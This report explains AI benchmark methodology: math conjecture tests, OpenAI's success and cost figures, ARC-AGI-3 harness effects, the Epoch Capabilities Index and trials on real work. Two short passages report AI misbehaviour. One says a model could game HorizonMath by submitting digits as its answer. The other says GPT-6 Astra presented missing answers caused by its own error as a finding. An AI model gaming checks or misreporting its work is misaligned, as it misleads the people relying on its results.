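Bloom calls the proof surprisingly short and elegant. Specialists had proved many special cases over six decades without finding it, which illustrates his warning that a famous problem may turn out to have a simple solution. He considers the proof of problem 571 the most difficult of the five and expects mathematicians to need time to understand it.

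### HorizonMath and OEIS Open

HorizonMath, a related benchmark, has 101 problems. Like Epoch AI's earlier set of open problems, it accepts answers that a program can test. Some problems ask for an exact formula for a number that mathematicians can so far only approximate. A formula passes if it agrees with the known value to many digits, so a formula that passes may still be wrong. A model could also cheat by submitting the digits, so HorizonMath uses another language model to reject such answers.

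OEIS Open consists of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, translated automatically into Lean. The larger number of conjectures reduces the effect of chance on the scores, but nobody selected them for their significance. Giving agents the offline papers and the more elaborate harness that Epoch AI uses for the Erdős conjectures made no difference to scores on OEIS Open.

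### Why the number of attempts matters

In August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a set of solutions to problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least ten years. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI claimed to have spent under $2,000 on each solution but did not say how many other problems it had tried without success. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of a social network for mathematicians, passed on a rumour that the company had tried about 500 problems. If that is true and the failures cost as much as the successes, each solution cost up to $100,000 with the failed attempts included.

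On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given an internal model about 4,000 problems, so the model produced a publishable result on about 9% of them. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from one prompt to one agent, which also limits how much human guidance can explain them.

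The success rate depends heavily on which of the 372 results one counts, since some are not full solutions. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the problems and solved special cases of another 27%. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results, but as of 10 October nobody had confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had by then withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

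| Test | Problems tried | Counted as a success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent run by Tsoukalas and colleagues | 353 Lean statements | 9 resolved in Lean | 2.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, benchmark run | 68 | 2 resolved in Lean | 3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, all attempts by Epoch AI | 68 | 5 resolved in Lean | 7% |
| OpenAI's October release | About 4,000 | About 156 with complete Lean proofs | 4% |
| OpenAI's October release | About 4,000 | About 234 full solutions | 6% |
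| OpenAI's October release | About 4,000 | 372 results of any kind | 9% |

These similar rates describe different models and different lists of problems. Bloom chose his 68 for their difficulty, while Tsoukalas and colleagues used whatever problems volunteers had already translated. Leech and colleagues contrast the October rate with a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement. That difference does not show that the model got worse, because it could come from an easier list, more attempts per problem or a looser definition of success. As Jiang and colleagues note, Tao frames claims about AI's abilities in terms of the task, field, tools, cost, human supervision and criterion of success. Readers need all of these details to interpret a success rate.

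The same caution applies to cost. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result used about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this much computation costs $100 to $1,000. But the model tried nearly 11 problems for every result it produced. If the failures used as much computation as the successes, each result took the equivalent of about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro and cost between $1,100 and $11,000, including the failures. The top of that range is close to the $10,000 per solution in Epoch AI's benchmark run, where the model also had to write every proof in Lean.

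OpenAI's release addresses some of Tao's complaints, but it does not replace a controlled test. The company published prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the results. It had not made the model available, so outsiders could not run it on the same problems with the same budget as competing models.

### The solved conjectures and the shrinking list

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, listed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved in its 29 October update, the latest as of late November. They include problems 1, 74, 126, 548 and 571, which Astra had solved by September. The other twelve were therefore solved in under two months, and OpenAI's October release solved many of the problems on the list at once. The 17 solutions amount to 25% of the benchmark, but this figure counts solutions from any source, whatever they cost and whether or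 not AI was involved, so it is not a score for any model.

Once solutions are public, developers may train new models on them. This had not affected any score by 29 October, because the training data of every model Epoch AI had tested ended in June or earlier, before anyone had solved any of the conjectures. For later models, Epoch AI can remove the conjectures solved before a model's training data ended and compare all models on the rest.

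This prevents contamination but makes comparisons with older models unfair. A model trained on text up to November 2026 would have at most 51 conjectures left. GPT-6 Astra's score on those is zero, because both of its successes are among the 17 that Epoch AI would remove. If the new model solved one of the 51, it would appear to have overtaken Astra, even if Astra had been just as likely to solve conjectures of that difficulty. The removed conjectures can still reveal a weakness if the new model fails one, since it may even have seen the solution.

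## Comparing models when tests saturate: ARC-AGI, a combined index and trials on real work

The strongest models score near the maximum on GPQA Diamond, the corrected SWE-bench Pro and FrontierMath Tier 4, so these tests can no longer show which of them is better. To compare them, testers can write a harder test, combine the results of many tests, or give the models real work. A harder test can also saturate quickly. The best score on the third version of ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests, rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 100% in November, although the model that scored 100% scored only 70.3% in a different harness.

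### Puzzles for people without training

The AI researcher François Chollet released the first version, ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The tasks need no language or specialist knowledge, only basic ideas such as objects and shapes. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the paper on the newest version, reports that people take about 30 seconds on average to solve a task from ARC-AGI-1 and five minutes for one from ARC-AGI-2, which came out in March 2025.

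ARC-AGI uses ordinary people's performance as its standard for difficulty. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two testers scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and together solved all of them. Two to ten members of the public tried each ARC-AGI-2 task, and at least two people solved each task in the final set.

The foundation reports top scores only on hidden tasks, so developers can't train on the answers, but they can still train on similar puzzles. They can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and learn from the correct ones, millions of times. The foundation believes something like this happened with both early versions of ARC-AGI, whether or not developers intended it. Its evidence is a puzzle given to Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think as a grid of numbers. In its reasoning, the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches ARC-AGI's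 colour code, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the test. The model had clearly seen ARC-AGI data, but one example doesn't show how much this raised its score.

The best verified commercial model scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2 in December 2025, according to ARC Prize. By June 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 89.2%, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November. On ARC-AGI-1, ten releases from three companies since June have all scored 98.5%. They may all be failing the same one or two tasks, either because those tasks are too hard or because their official answers are wrong.

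### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a game

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small games. The model receives a board of 64 × 64 cells in 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The prompt includes the instruction to win, but not how the game works or what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, starting with an easy one. Of the 135 games, 25 are public. The hidden games are harder and mostly work differently, so practice on the public ones helps less.

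To choose the games, the foundation had 486 members of the public try 414 candidate games at a testing centre in San Francisco. Ten people attempted each one, and a game qualified if at least two finished every level. As many as eight in ten may have failed a given game, so the foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean that a typical person can. Many of the games had at least six solvers, though.

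The score depends on how many actions the model needs. If a typical successful person finished a level in *h* actions and the model took *a*, the model scores (*h*/*a*)² on that level, with a cap just above 1. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so a model that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. If it takes twice as many actions as people on those three levels, it scores 10%.

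The harness stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as a human on a level. Because the score squares the ratio of human to model actions, a model that finished every level just within this limit would score 1/25, or 4%. So the March 2026 scores, from 0.1% for Grok 4.20 to 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, don't by themselves show that the models could finish almost no levels. Squaring also makes later progress look faster, because a model that halves its actions quadruples its score.

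### One model, two scores

A game takes many turns, so the result depends on what the model retains between turns. At first ARC Prize gave every model the same short prompt and no tools, and carried forward only the model's visible replies. It wanted to exclude harnesses that contain strategies for these games. With a harness from researchers at Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but stayed at 0% on another.

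However, the models also do much of their thinking in hidden reasoning, which the official harness discarded after each action. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes the dispute that followed in August. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% in the official harness, compared with 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI reran its model with software that kept the reasoning and summarised older material, and claimed a score above Opus 5's. ARC Prize replied that it excluded developers' own settings from its official scores to keep the comparison fair.

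When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it with both the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness lets the model select notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
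|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The 99.9% that OpenAI announced for Astra is thus consistent with ARC Prize's 62.7%. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's draft announcement gave 98.6%, which matches the Provider Adapter result at maximum effort. The published table uses each model's best score at any effort, which probably explains the change.

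GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores in November also come from different harnesses. It scored 100% with the adapted harness and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives Claude Fable 5.2's score with the standard harness as 79%. ARC Prize's results page lists the model at 97.7%, presumably with the adapted harness.

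| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |

Both the ranking of the two November models and whether the test is saturated depend on the harness. The adapter leaves no room for improvement, while the standard harness leaves at least 20 points. But the hidden set that ARC Prize uses for commercial models has only 55 games. If we treat them as a random sample, the standard error of a score near 70% could be as large as 6 points, so even Fable 5.2's nine-point lead in the standard harness is uncertain.

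ARC Prize argues that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, which also gives every company the same conditions. But the human testers could remember their reasoning from one move to the next. The adapter is closer to how they played, so its scores are better evidence of whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game. The standard scores partly measure how well a model writes notes to itself, which may be why Astra did worse in that harness at low effort than with no reasoning at all.

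Mixing scores from the two harnesses exaggerates progress. The results page lists all ARC-AGI-3 scores in a single column without labeling the harness. It shows GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September, a gain of 92 points, but the gain in the standard harness was about 55 points. The o3 scores on FrontierMath were hard to compare for a similar reason, but ARC Prize ran one model in both harnesses, so the size of the effect is known.

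With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI in this way. However, the measure doesn't include computation. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while the human testers earned about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. ARC Prize does not regard the result as proof of general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite endings.

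### A single scale for many tests

Replacing saturated tests makes it hard to follow progress over several years, because old models score near zero on the new test and new models score near 100% on the old one. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this by jointly estimating the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and fit it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The method has to handle many missing scores, since these cover only about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark.

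It gives each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The expected score is

1 / (1 + exp(−*α*(*C* − *D*))).

This is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that is flat near 0% and 100% and steepest in the middle. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. The slope is lower for a test whose items vary widely in difficulty.

Suppose an easy test has difficulty 0, a hard test has difficulty 4, and both have a slope of 1. Three models with capabilities 1, 3 and 5 should then get these scores.

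| Model | Capability | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 73.1% | 4.7% |
| B | 3 | 95.3% | 26.9% |
| C | 5 | 99.3% | 73.1% |

B and C are only 4 points apart on the easy test, which is saturated for both, but 46 points apart on the hard test.

The method works backwards from scores like these. Solving the formula for *C* gives

*C* = *D* + ln(*s*/(1 − *s*))/*α*,

where *s* is the score. Now suppose that nobody ran A on the hard test or C on the easy one. A's score of 73.1% on the easy test gives it a capability of 1, and B's 95.3% gives it 3. B scored 26.9% on the hard test, which puts B one unit below that test's difficulty, so the difficulty must be 4. C's 73.1% on the hard test then gives C a capability of 5. A and C are four units apart, although they have no test in common, because B took both.

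This calculation assumed that the slope of the hard test was already known. In practice, estimating it requires several models with scores on both tests. Ho and colleagues left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks for a similar reason. They chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones overall, with a small penalty on extreme values.

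Stretching or shifting the whole scale would fit the scores equally well, so Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older and fairly easy test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI converts the results to larger numbers for the published index. GPT-6 Astra's score of 166 is therefore not a percentage, and only its difference from other models' scores is meaningful.

On the original scale, the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The pace nearly doubled around April 2024. By itself, this is weak evidence of an acceleration, because the same procedure also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that didn't have one.

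### How faulty tests and the choice of tests affect the index

Label errors lower the highest possible score, but the formula assumes that a strong enough model can reach 100%. Suppose 10% of the items on the easy test are impossible to get right. B would score 85.7% and C 89.4%. The formula converts these scores to capabilities of 1.8 and 2.1, so a real gap of 2 units shrinks to 0.3. The hard test would partly correct this, because C's score on it is much too high for a capability of 2.1. But if errors affect many of the tests, the index will make strong models look too similar. Ho and colleagues included the first version of FrontierMath, which has a ceiling near 57%, among their benchmarks.

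Contamination raises the estimated capability of a model that has seen the items. If B scored 40% on the hard test instead of 26.9% because some items had leaked, its estimated capability from that test would be 3.6 instead of 3. The easy test would do little to correct the error, because a model with a capability of 3.6 should score 97.3% on it, only two points more than B did. If every model had seen the items, the main effect would be to make the test's estimated difficulty too low.

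A score far from the prediction can reveal a problem but not its cause. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Ho and colleagues took this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrated on code. But the models could also have beaten the prediction on SWE-bench Verified by memorizing published fixes.

The largest assumption is that one number can describe a model's ability. Ho and colleagues accept that this is false, but made the assumption for simplicity and found that it predicts most scores fairly well. They cite a separate analysis of nearly the same data, in which a second factor also mattered. This factor, named "Claudiness", combines strong coding with weaker vision and mathematics.

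When models have different strengths, their ranking depends on which tests the index includes. GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the ECI and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164, but on software tests alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Fable 5.1 also leads on Artificial Analysis's combined index, by 65.7 to 61.2, according to OpenAI's announcement. Even splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would change the ECI, because it would nearly double that benchmark's influence.

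The method also has trouble estimating the difficulty of new tests. When nearly every model scores close to zero, the scores lie on the flat part of the curve and give little information about how hard the test is. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Scores from outside Epoch AI may also come from different harnesses for different models, and the ARC-AGI-3 results show how much the harness can affect a score.

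### Epoch AI's trial on its own work

An index cannot measure abilities that none of its benchmarks test. Epoch AI therefore began testing models on its own staff's work. In an early trial, described in its *How close is AI to taking my job*, the researcher Anson Ho counted a task as completed only if he would want to use the result. The models failed all his tasks.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports on a larger version from October, with five categories of work. The tasks included designing graphics, planning research and running a pilot experiment. Epoch AI graded the output against a rubric listing the requirements it would expect an employee to meet. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came first, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

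Tests with answer keys seldom detect the kinds of failure that occurred here. In the pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphics to work from, but put so much information into its own chart that it was hard to read.

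In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of the ECI. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although their ECI scores are about equal. None met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble identifying the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

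A model can average 82% without completing any tasks because one serious fault is enough to make a piece of work unusable. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model has an 82% chance of meeting each one, independently of the rest. It would meet all ten only 14% of the time (0.82¹⁰). Hong and colleagues add that the models may have met mostly the easier requirements, so a score of 65% doesn't mean a task is 65% of the way to automation.

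The 17-point gap is weaker evidence than the failure to meet the standard. If the November trial used the same five categories, and the gap between the two models had a standard deviation of 20 points across them, the standard error of the average gap would be 20/√5, or about 9 points. A different set of office tasks could then easily have produced a much smaller gap. Grading by hand adds uncertainty, because two managers may disagree about whether a chart is clear enough. Epoch AI could measure this disagreement by having several people grade the same work without knowing whether a model or an employee produced it.

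Not all larger trials elsewhere favour Fable 5.2. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 professional tasks in eleven fields, including law, biology and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, despite doing poorly at software engineering. Fable 5.2's lead at Epoch AI may therefore be specific to that organisation's work.

Models also score low in trials that test whether a customer would accept their work, but the scores are rising. In the Remote Labor Index, human evaluators compare a model's work on freelance projects with a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the share of projects on which the best model did at least as well as the professional rose from 2.5% to 15.8%, which Claude Fable 5 scored. The newer models also had a better harness, so improvements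 in the models account for only part of the increase.

Epoch AI's result also depends on which tasks remain in the trial. Before the October report, Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt. If it removes each task once a model can do it, only tasks that models fail will remain, and "none met the standard on any task" will stay true however many tasks models take over. Epoch AI now partly automates the chart-making in its daily work, but the task no longer counts towards any model's score.
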